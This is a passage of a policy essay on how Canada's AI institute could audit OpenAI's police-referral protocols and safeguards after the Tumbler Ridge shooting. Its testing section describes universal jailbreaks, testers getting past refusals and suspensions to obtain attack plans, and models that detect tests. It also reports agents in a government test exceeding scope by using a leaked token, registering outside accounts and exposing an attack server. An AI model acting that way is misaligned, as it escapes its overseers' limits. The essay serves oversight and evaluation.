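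Either company can probably end its arrangement when it likes. Gyges (2026) objected in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. That objection holds even if METR's staff are excellent and Anthropic is sincere. Anthropic prefers the comparison to a bank examiner, but a bank cannot dismiss the regulator the examiner works for.

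For the Canadian question, the scope of the assessments matters more than any of these terms. OpenAI's first four assessments concern how models behave in training and internal use, not which users the company reports to the police.

### How would anyone notice a broken promise?

An information commitment obliges a company to supply information, whereas access lets a reviewer look for it. OpenAI's promises to Canada include several types of information commitment, which differ mainly in how visible a breach would be.

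A single report is the simplest to check, because the government would eventually notice if OpenAI never delivered the full report it promised on its new detection systems. Gaps in a report are harder to notice. Agreeing on the questions beforehand would help, because an unanswered question is easier to spot than a missing topic.

A standing duty to notify applies whenever a certain event occurs, for example when a company finds a user who poses an imminent threat. If the police hear nothing, they cannot tell whether there was no threat, the company missed it, or the company kept it to itself. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, nobody outside OpenAI had any reason to ask about the banned account. A government might learn of a failure from a leak, a whistleblower or the harm itself, but these are poor substitutes for a routine check. Requiring regular statements would at least make someone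 at the company responsible for saying when there was nothing to report. To verify these statements, a reviewer would have to examine cases that the company did not refer.

The RCMP can easily verify OpenAI's contact point by calling it and seeing whether anyone answers. But this proves little, because information passes only if one side decides to use the contact point, and OpenAI could keep its promise to provide one without referring anyone.

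A company's review of its old cases could reveal exactly what the government wants to know, but only the company can see whether it did the review properly. If OpenAI re-examined the cases it had flagged and sent twelve to the RCMP, the police would not know whether it had reread fifty cases or fifty thousand, or whether the criteria had changed again in the meantime. To be useful, a disclosure would have to include at least the number of cases reviewed, the period they came from, the number referred and the test applied. Even then, someone outside the company would need to reread a sample of the cases that OpenAI left closed.

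### Matching access to assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit's evidence justifies. They run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and higher levels call for deeper access. The scale would distinguish an institute that only reads OpenAI's protocol from one that checks a random sample of cases, which has far better grounds for its conclusion even if both report that the system is sound. The paper also recommends that auditors look at the whole organisation, which suits the Canadian case because employees decide whether to call the police.

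A review based on documents and written answers would probably rank at or below the lowest level of such a scale. Publishing the level beside the conclusion would discourage a minister from presenting a document review as a full audit. But a single level for the whole company could mislead, because an evaluator might have exceptional access to a model's private reasoning and none to the records of banned users. The level therefore has to apply to a particular claim.

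Deeper access takes more staff time and money, though perhaps less than one might expect. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks, or a little over half a person-year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Apollo's pilot will take about two person-years if all six people work on it full time. Canada's institute, with around $10 million a year from its original budget, could afford one project of that size. It would struggle to keep a team inside every frontier developer, and people with the right skills may be scarcer than the money. If companies paid, the institute would spend less, but the auditor would have a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to this problem. METR and Transluce took no payment for their embedded work,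 although the companies covered the computing costs.

Security is a more serious objection, since every outsider with access gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near-misses. In a separate post, METR (2026) says it uses animal codenames for unreleased models, keeps secret copies of its code for each evaluation, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's output. Working on the company's own premises and devices, as Transluce's staff will, reduces the risk further because less material has to leave the company.

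Trade secrecy is the broadest reason companies can give for refusing to share information. It is a strong reason to withhold training methods, which a competitor could copy, but a weaker one for withholding a referral protocol, because a rival gains little from knowing when OpenAI calls the police. A better reason to keep the exact criteria secret is that users might otherwise word threats to stay below the threshold for referral. That would justify withholding some details from the public, but not from an institute that can keep them confidential.

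## What can reading a company's protocols establish?

Suppose OpenAI gives Canada's institute its entire referral protocol, including the structured criteria and the version in force in June 2025. By reading it, the institute could learn whether the company had a rule for a case like the shooter's, who had to apply it, and how much it left to their judgement, but not whether anyone followed it. Reading also couldn't show that the rule would work if followed, because that depends on how rare dangerous users are, how well the software finds them, and how many innocent people it flags.

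### What a reviewer looks for

A reviewer can start by checking that a rule exists. Without a written rule, each decision falls to whoever is on duty, and nobody can judge afterwards whether it was wrong. OpenAI clearly had a rule on police referrals in June 2025. Its public descriptions don't make clear whether it has rules for less obvious situations, such as a user who reports somebody else's plan, or for what staff should send the police once they decide to refer. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained about what was sent, saying that OpenAI had handed over only one side of the conversation.

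Checking coverage is harder because the reviewer needs a list of known dangers to compare with the protocol. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one such danger, which is that some risks emerge only across separate conversations that may each look harmless alone. OpenAI addresses this with the "safety summary", a short note on earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time and that ChatGPT uses if a serious concern arises later. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, these changes improved safe responses by 52 per cent in cases involving harm to others, but that figure covers only ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the staff who decide on referrals also see the summaries, or what they can see after a summary expires. A reviewer with the protocol could probably check both in an afternoon.

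A reviewer should also compare a protocol with the company's related rules. OpenAI's *law enforcement policy* (2025) governs the opposite situation, in which the police ask the company for a user's data. OpenAI requires valid legal process before it answers such a request from American authorities, with a separate test for emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury. If that emergency test is easier to meet than the test for referrals, OpenAI could release a conversation when an officer asks about it but not report the same conversation when only its own staff have seen it. Such a difference may be justified, since the officer's request is itself a sign of trouble, but a reviewer should find out whether it is deliberate.

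A criterion is precise enough if two trained people who read the same conversation separately would usually reach the same answer. A word like "credible" isn't that precise without examples or a scoring sheet, which the structured criteria may contain. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the shooter's posts before the company decided against a referral. That suggests the criteria left much to the reviewers' judgment, although people can disagree about a hard case under any rule.

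A protocol can also name who makes the final decision to call the police, but only a record shows who made it in a particular case. OpenAI's April post does not identify the decision-maker, and the question is now disputed in the lawsuits over the shooting. Jung (2026), a lawyer writing for the South Korean news site iNews24, reports that the plaintiffs accuse management of only banning the user after the safety team recommended telling the police. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. Jung advises companies to settle in advance who decides and how they weigh the detail of a threat, its target and its timing, and to keep the reasons and approvals in a form that nobody can alter later.

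The reviewer still lacks an accepted standard for police referrals, and OpenAI's own threshold can't serve as one. Jung points out that a company may have had a legal duty to act on a conversation that fell short of its threshold, because a court decides what the law required. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September 2026 to recover its public costs. It also wants a court order changing how the company handles violent conversations, so a judge may set a standard before the institute does.

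### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

Auditors of company accounts and computer security distinguish between design effectiveness, which documents can show, and operating effectiveness, which they cannot. Design effectiveness is whether a procedure would achieve its purpose if people followed it. Operating effectiveness is whether people did follow it, and whether it worked, over a stated period.

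Suppose a company requires two managers to approve every payment above $10,000. The rule is meant to stop a dishonest manager from paying a friend, but its design is unsound if that manager can pick a subordinate as the second approver. An auditor can often spot this flaw by reading the rule and asking a few questions, but needs the payment records to find out whether two managers approved last year's payments.

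Security auditors distinguish between the design of a company's controls and their operation. Many cloud companies commission a "SOC 2" report to reassure customers about how they protect data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, often six months or a year. Customers know which type they are getting, but the public cannot tell from a minister's announcement that an institute is examining a company's "protocols" whether the review covers operation as well as design.

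A review of written rules alone can support conclusions only about their design, and it is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. For example, if a protocol tells staff to refer only users who name a date, a reader can see that it will miss people who don't. If the reader finds no such fault, the protocol may still fail because the software flags the wrong conversations or the company has too few people to read them all.

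The competing accounts of June 2025 also imply different failures. In O'Leary's account, staff compared the user's activity with the threshold and found that it fell short. If so, the procedure operated as intended and its design was at fault. In the plaintiffs' account, staff wanted to tell the police and management stopped them. If that is right, either somebody departed from the procedure or the procedure allowed management to override the staff. OpenAI's main remedy, a looser test for referral, would address the failure in its own account but neither of these. The old protocol would help the institute a little by showing who had authority, but the institute would need the case file to choose between the accounts.

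### Grading companies from their documents

Researchers have tried to grade AI companies by reading their documents, mainly their safety frameworks for models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F, when only four companies had published a framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

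The most detailed grades come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI. SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept, at least in words. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions, 25 per cent for a sparse, partial treatment and 75 per cent for substantial detail with minor gaps. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

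All twelve companies scored low, from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. None of the twelve committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark from industries with decades of practice, so the median doesn't mean that the typical company does 18 per cent of what safety requires.

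The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on a panel instead. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators in total. The organisation gathered evidence up to 3 June, including public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only the domains that suited their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The organisation averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. OpenAI scored 2.28 overall on a scale where an A is worth 4. The index lists this score as a C in its table but as a C+ in its text.

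Five companies appear in both studies and have a published framework:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The near agreement between the rankings is weaker corroboration than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI, which also shared its underlying evidence. Different criteria can change the results considerably. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating project that counts a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

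Through close reading, the panel found that OpenAI's framework lets the company's leadership override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that several developers allow themselves to relax their requirements if competitors don't apply similar ones. Anyone can check such findings against the text, and they matter even if nobody has yet used these provisions.

The grades measure what companies have written, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues took the frameworks at face value, so a company with strong practices and thin documents could rank below one with weak practices and thorough documents. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual report on a model's testing), although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute also could not verify individual companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were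 truthful.

The scores also don't measure design effectiveness very well. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process, and they acknowledge that a company could score well for defining a threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. They write that judging quality would have required internal documents and data on whether the safeguards worked as intended. A grade's label can also mislead. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but the panel gave each a D- for safety frameworks, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

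OpenAI's C+ concerns dangerous models and doesn't measure how the company handles dangerous users. But Canada's institute could adapt the method by writing criteria for referral protocols and scoring several companies' rules item by item. Stelling and colleagues published a supporting quotation and their reasoning for each of their 780 scores, so readers can judge the scores for themselves. If a protocol were confidential, the institute would probably have to leave out the quotations, and readers would have to trust its scores.

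### How OpenAI changed its threshold

A document review should be especially well suited to comparing an old rule with a new one, but the reviewer needs the actual texts. O'Leary described OpenAI's old threshold as "credible and imminent planning". On his website, michaelgeist.ca (2026), Michael Geist quoted it as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which is close to OpenAI's description of its current test. If the old test required planning, OpenAI has switched from judging what a user does to judging what its staff predict. If the old test already concerned risk, the wording has barely changed and the difference is in how staff interpret it.

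O'Leary's version implies the larger change, which a few hypothetical users can illustrate. Suppose one user names a former workplace, describes a rifle and says the attack will be on Friday. Under either test, staff should refer the user if they believe the threat. Another user writes about owning a rifle, hating former colleagues and having nothing left to lose, but mentions no place or day. Under a test that requires planning, staff could ban the account without calling the police, whereas under the current test they can call if the conversation as a whole suggests that danger is near. A complete plan was never enough by itself for a referral, because a novelist might supply a target, a weapon and a time for every chapter and pose no risk.

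The hardest case is a user who returns to violent fantasies for months without any sign of acting soon. OpenAI no longer requires a stated target, means and time for a referral, but it still requires the risk to be imminent. On a plain reading of that rule, its staff would not refer this user.

That matters because the attack in Tumbler Ridge came eight months after the ban, and in everyday English something eight months away is not imminent. Yet OpenAI says it would refer the account today. The messages may have pointed to an earlier attack that the shooter put off, or OpenAI's staff may now use "imminent" to mean that violence could happen at any time, which would make the test much broader than it sounds. The structured criteria might settle this, and the answer would be one of the most valuable things the institute could learn just by reading.

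The looser test is also harder for a reviewer to assess. Two people applying a checklist will rarely disagree about whether a conversation contains a target, a method and a date, and an outsider can check their answer. The looser test catches people whom a checklist would miss, but it relies more on staff judgement, so a reviewer can learn less from its text about what the company will do. A grader who marks down discretionary wording would probably prefer the checklist, even if the looser test prevented more attacks.

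### Would OpenAI refer the same account today?

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the banned account amounts to an admission that the old criteria gave the wrong result in this case. The institute could check the statement by applying the current criteria to the original messages, but that would not show that the criteria will work on the next dangerous user.

O'Leary wrote sixteen days after the shooting, when everyone at OpenAI knew what the user had done. A warning in a conversation is much easier to see after an attack than to pick out beforehand from many similar conversations. The timing of the new criteria counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because if it adopted them before the shooting, as the letter suggests, it did not write them to fit this case. But the people applying them knew the outcome and had a strong reason to want the criteria to catch this account. O'Leary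 also promised to keep strengthening the criteria "based on the Tumbler Ridge tragedy", so later versions will presumably catch the account because OpenAI wrote them with it in mind.

Almost any broad enough rule would catch the shooter's account. OpenAI could refer every account it bans for violence, or every user who mentions a gun, and either rule would pass the test while referring many harmless people to the police. Passing therefore doesn't distinguish a good rule from a bad one. A very narrow rule built around details of this shooter's messages could also pass, yet miss an attacker who wrote differently.

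Machine-learning researchers deal with this problem by testing a rule on cases that were not used to write it. The institute could similarly test the criteria on a random sample of accounts that OpenAI banned for violence. People who did not know what had happened to the users would apply the old and new criteria to each account, and the difference in results would show how much broader the new criteria are. The test would show much less about how many attacks the new criteria prevent, because so few banned users go on to kill anyone that the sample might not include any.

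O'Leary's claim also depends on OpenAI finding the account. OpenAI missed the shooter's second account, and no referral criteria can help with an account that staff never see. Even if OpenAI had made a referral, Jung notes that nobody has yet proved that telling the police would have prevented the attack.

### Why most flagged users would be innocent

Looser criteria would matter less if software could pick out the dangerous users. But dangerous users are extremely rare, so even a detector that makes few mistakes can flag far more harmless users than dangerous ones.

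The following numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, of whom 120 are planning violence. A detector catches 99 per cent of those 120 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

- Dangerous users flagged: 120 × 0.99 = about 119
- Innocent users flagged: 1,199,999,880 × 0.001 = about 1,200,000
- Chance that a flagged user is dangerous: 119 ÷ (119 + 1,200,000) = about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

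The detector correctly clears about 99.9 per cent of innocent users, but because there are ten million innocent users for every dangerous one, it flags roughly 10,000 innocent users for each real case.

Human reviewers would then have to find the 119 dangerous users among 1.2 million. At ten minutes each, that would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred people working full time for a year. Even if the reviewers recognised every dangerous user and wrongly referred only 1 per cent of the innocent ones, the police would receive referrals for about 12,000 innocent people, roughly a hundred for each real case. To refer no more innocent people than dangerous ones, the reviewers could wrongly refer only about one innocent user in every 10,000.

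OpenAI's actual figure, just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, is far lower. Either its software flags far fewer people than the imaginary detector or its staff dismiss nearly all of them, and probably both. As Rijo observes, the company did not disclose how many users or conversations the referrals came from, so outsiders can't work out how severe the filtering is or how many dangerous users it removes along with the innocent. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. But Rijo found no commitment to include the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country, and the company will decide which findings are "meaningful".

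Real detection is more complicated than this example. A dangerous user may send hundreds of messages, which gives the software many chances to flag them, and staff can look for patterns over time. Nobody knows how many people are planning violence, and many who think about it never act. More favourable assumptions reduce the imbalance but don't remove it. With ten times as many dangerous users, the same detector would still flag about a thousand innocent people for each dangerous one.

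### Who should choose the threshold?

A company can reduce false alarms by making its detector stricter, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for. The table compares three settings for the same imaginary population, again with assumed error rates.

| Setting | Dangerous users caught | Dangerous users missed | Innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 119 | 1 | 1,200,000 |
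| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 108 | 12 | 120,000 |
| Strict: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 84 | 36 | 12,000 |

Moving from the loose setting to the middle one spares more than a million innocent people from having a stranger read their conversations, but it also misses eleven more people who are planning violence. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on facts, such as how many of the eleven would have carried out their plans and whether the police would have stopped them. It also depends on how much privacy people should give up to prevent a rare but terrible crime, which no one can determine by testing the software.

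Staff face the same choice when they decide whom to refer to the police, with more at stake for the user. According to *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post, Anthropic reported a man to the San Francisco police in August 2026 over messages that seemed to threaten Amodei, its chief executive. The man had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and suggested that he had Amodei "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he was joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him. Anthropic's decision is easy to defend because the messages mentioned a target and a weapon. But the case shows that even under a fairly demanding test, companies will sometimes report somebody who says he meant no harm.

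Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably tell whether a conversation is purely hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, thought forcing companies to build a surveillance system was probably going too far, but took seriously the worry that AI gives people information that could help them carry out a mass killing.

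Companies have their own reasons to care where the threshold for reporting a user is set. Jung writes that under Korean law, a company that stays silent may be accused of negligence, while one that reports a user may have to prove that the danger was urgent enough to justify breaching the user's privacy. A company that searches for dangerous conversations may also take on more responsibility than one that doesn't. If courts agree, a lawsuit over a missed warning could perversely lead cautious companies to search less.

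With enough data, Canada's institute could estimate the real figures for a table like the one above. It could tell Solomon how many people each setting would expose to human review or a police visit, and roughly how many threats each would miss. But scientists have no special authority to choose among the settings, and OpenAI currently makes that choice for its Canadian users. If the institute simply called the threshold "appropriate", it would endorse a particular balance between safety and privacy without telling the public what that balance was.

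## What does testing the model and its safeguards add?

Testing shows how ChatGPT behaves, while OpenAI's documents can only describe it. A bad result is strong evidence of a problem, but a good result is much weaker evidence of safety.

### Abilities and safeguards

To find the most a model can do when testing it for dangerous abilities, an institute sets hard tasks and tries to remove anything that might hold the model back. OpenAI (2026) describes one such test, which the UK AI Security Institute began in July 2026. The institute told AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on a computer) to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a "flag" from the last one. It gave them live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also disabled the classifiers on OpenAI's model that normally block hacking, because a blocked attempt would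 not show what the model could do.

In a safeguard test, testers assume that the model could do harm and check whether its protections prevent it. They look for jailbreaks as an attacker would. Jailbreaks are ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and the most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Testers may attack one layer of protection at a time, such as a classifier, or the whole product as a customer would use it.

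Tests of a model's abilities matter most where the danger depends on rare skill, as with biological weapons. Planning a shooting takes little expertise, so for the Canadian case it is more useful to test the safeguards.

### What government testers have found

In July 2025, the US centre looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and, according to OpenAI, found two. Under certain conditions, they could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where that user had logged in. The testers first thought that the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker, but they later got past those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The full attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

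An attacker who fails can often try again, so a 50 per cent success rate per attempt understates the risk. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 75 per cent after two attempts and 97 per cent after five. A team with less time, or with no specialist in AI agents, might have stopped at the testers' first judgement and reported two harmless bugs.

In 2025, the British institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI repaired the product, retrained classifiers and corrected how it enforced its policies. One group of weaknesses let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. OpenAI writes that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation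 flags, so a real attacker would probably be noticed and eventually banned.

The last step of that argument is a prediction, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. They saw the flags but not what OpenAI would have done about them. A ban also stops an attacker only if the company notices when the same person opens another account, which OpenAI failed to do with the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

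*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports a test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In the spring, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced feasible plans in under 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards every time, including refusals and account suspensions, but got around them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. None of the information was new, but the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

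ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform and did not disclose which platform gave which result. We therefore can't use the results to rank the companies or estimate a failure rate. They do show that a determined person could defeat the safeguards on all four products as they stood in the spring. All four companies told the GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards, but only a new test could show by how much.

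### How much does a clean result prove?

One successful attack proves that an attack is possible, at least on that version and in those conditions, and other testers can try to repeat it. If the testers find no successful attack, either none exists or they missed it. If the trials are independent and random, statistics can put an upper limit on how much the testers are likely to have missed.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in a proportion *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing no dangerous answers in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

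(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure put a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/300, or 1 per cent, on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A rate of 1 per cent across a billion conversations would mean ten million dangerous answers, but the test would also have found no failures if the true number were zero.

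| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Upper bound on failures in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

Even these bounds overstate what testers can learn from most real tests, because testers' prompts are not a random sample of what people type. A random sample would be nearly useless. If one conversation in 100,000 involved a plan for violence, 300 random conversations would almost certainly include none, and the testers would learn only how safely ChatGPT responds to ordinary requests. Testers therefore write dangerous prompts themselves, but then the bound applies to prompts like theirs, and nobody knows how closely those resemble real attackers' messages. The prompts also may not be independent, since 300 rewordings of one request can amount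 to little more than a single trial.

The mismatch can make a product look worse than it is, because testers push harder than almost any customer. It can also make the product look better than it is, because attackers keep trying different wordings until one works, and then they may share it. A safeguard that fails on one wording in a million offers little protection once somebody has published that wording. For this kind of threat, the effort needed to find a jailbreak is a better measure than the failure rate. The British testers reported that effort in general terms.

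Failure rates are more helpful for comparing products, because a tester can put the same prompts to each one. In the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), multi-step attacks got past the safeguards of Anthropic's model about 2 per cent of the time and those of Google's Gemini 62 per cent of the time. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, although different attacks might have narrowed it. The Observatory left out child sexual exploitation material because of its legal status, so an outside test can leave the gravest harms unexamined.

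### Why a model can look safer than it is

Some models can tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test and still be dangerous in use. A model may also attempt something harmful because it takes the situation for a test. Testers can reduce both problems by making their prompts look like ordinary use. Because the GAO tested covertly, the companies also had no chance to treat its accounts differently.

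A model can also look safe because the testers are bad at elicitation, which means getting it to show everything it can do. Vague instructions, missing tools or a small budget can make a capable model seem weak. The British institute guarded against this in July 2026 by providing internet access and disabling the classifiers. The result showed that thorough elicitation can also be dangerous.

The institute had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks, and the instructions listed several systems as out of bounds. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Most involved models from another developer, but two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it exposed a server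 containing attack code to the public internet. That setup did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

The institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began. The institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour, then told OpenAI on 3 August. It thinks one possible cause was that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. That is a fault in the test, but the episode is also evidence that the models, given a goal and an unclear boundary, can take steps outside the simulation that the task does not require. Without the number of runs, the 19 events can't be turned into a failure rate, and the split between the two developers doesn't show whose models are more likely to do this.

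Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI, had a different accident at about the same time. It meant to keep its test offline, but a configuration error connected the test to the internet, and the name Irregular had invented for a fictional target belonged to a real website. The model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. To run tests like these, Canada's institute would need secure facilities and constant monitoring as well as good researchers.

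Test results also go out of date. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 was more likely than the older GPT-4o to give harmful answers when researchers put the same 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to both models. GPT-4o's results would therefore have understated how often its successor gave harmful answers. A company can also change its safeguards, age checks or settings without releasing a new model. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that a November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's parental controls predates the company's current product for teenagers and so can't show how that product performs.

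The best way to check whether a result still holds is to repeat the test. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, did this for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. It had tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens that August, the institute ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed and some had become worse. This shows why an institute should not rely on a favourable result for long. It doesn't prove that the new features caused the decline, because OpenAI could have changed other things in the same weeks.

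A short test can miss problems that develop slowly. The GAO tested each platform for less than a day, whereas a real user may return to the same grievance for months. OpenAI's safeguards increasingly take earlier conversations into account, so a new test account may get different treatment from one with a long history. The Youth AI Safety Institute found signs of this difference when it tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents.

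### Testing the alerts behind the chatbot

OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's and promises to notify them in certain high-risk situations. These alerts are the closest thing to a police referral that an outsider can test, because both require OpenAI to detect a dangerous conversation and decide whether to tell somebody. A tester can pose as a parent and wait for the alert, but only OpenAI and the police know about a referral.

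In November 2026, the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, also known as the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, published *Safety Not Found*, a test of ChatGPT's replies and alerts. The group set up accounts for four imaginary 13-year-olds in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada, each with a linked parent in the same region. Its researchers sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drug abuse. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41 per cent of the prompts received harmful answers. The researchers then tried to get round the safeguards on the remaining prompts, for instance by presenting a request as homework or fiction, and the total rose to 82 per cent.

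ChatGPT gave harmful answers to about 49 prompts at the first attempt, and simple tricks then worked on about 49 of the other 71. The 82 per cent figure is the share of prompts that got a harmful answer at some point, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT answers such requests harmfully. The group also counted an answer as harmful if it contained enabling information alongside a warning or a crisis line. That is defensible because a child can ignore the warning, but a narrower definition would have given a lower figure. The group also has an interest in the result. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports the group's statement that its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

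The alerts did worse than the replies. The Irish parent received two alerts and the British parent one, all about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received none. No parent received an alert about the conversations on eating disorders, although OpenAI had said in August that it was adding alerts on that subject.

One account is far too little evidence to conclude that the alerts don't work in Canada, and the difference between two alerts and none could easily be chance. The larger test in October also produced few alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall count and reports that OpenAI disputed the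 findings. The only alerts went to parents linked to accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute inferred that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

That inference is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it. The software may have failed to flag the messages on the new accounts. Or it may have flagged them, and a reviewer may have decided that they fell short of the threshold or recognised a test. Some alerts may have been slow, since Common Sense Media found in tests of an earlier version that they often arrived more than 24 hours late. A parent who receives no alert can't tell which of these happened. Each needs a different remedy, and OpenAI's records would show which one occurred.

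Tests of how chatbots reply to violent users have the same limit. In March 2026, a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN published tests in which researchers posed as teenagers planning attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of ten popular chatbots helped them. The finding matters for the Canadian review because conversations of this kind prompted it, but the finding doesn't show whether any company flagged the accounts or considered calling the police.

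Outsiders can test a few more parts of the system, those where OpenAI's procedure sends them a response. The campaign group once submitted twenty reports of harmful content through the company's European complaints form and received one response, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Since July 2026, OpenAI has promised to alert parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, in an update to its *Einführung von Kindersicherungen*, the German version of its parental controls page. A tester could check that promise by getting such an account banned, but OpenAI's rules prohibit unsolicited safety testing and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*.

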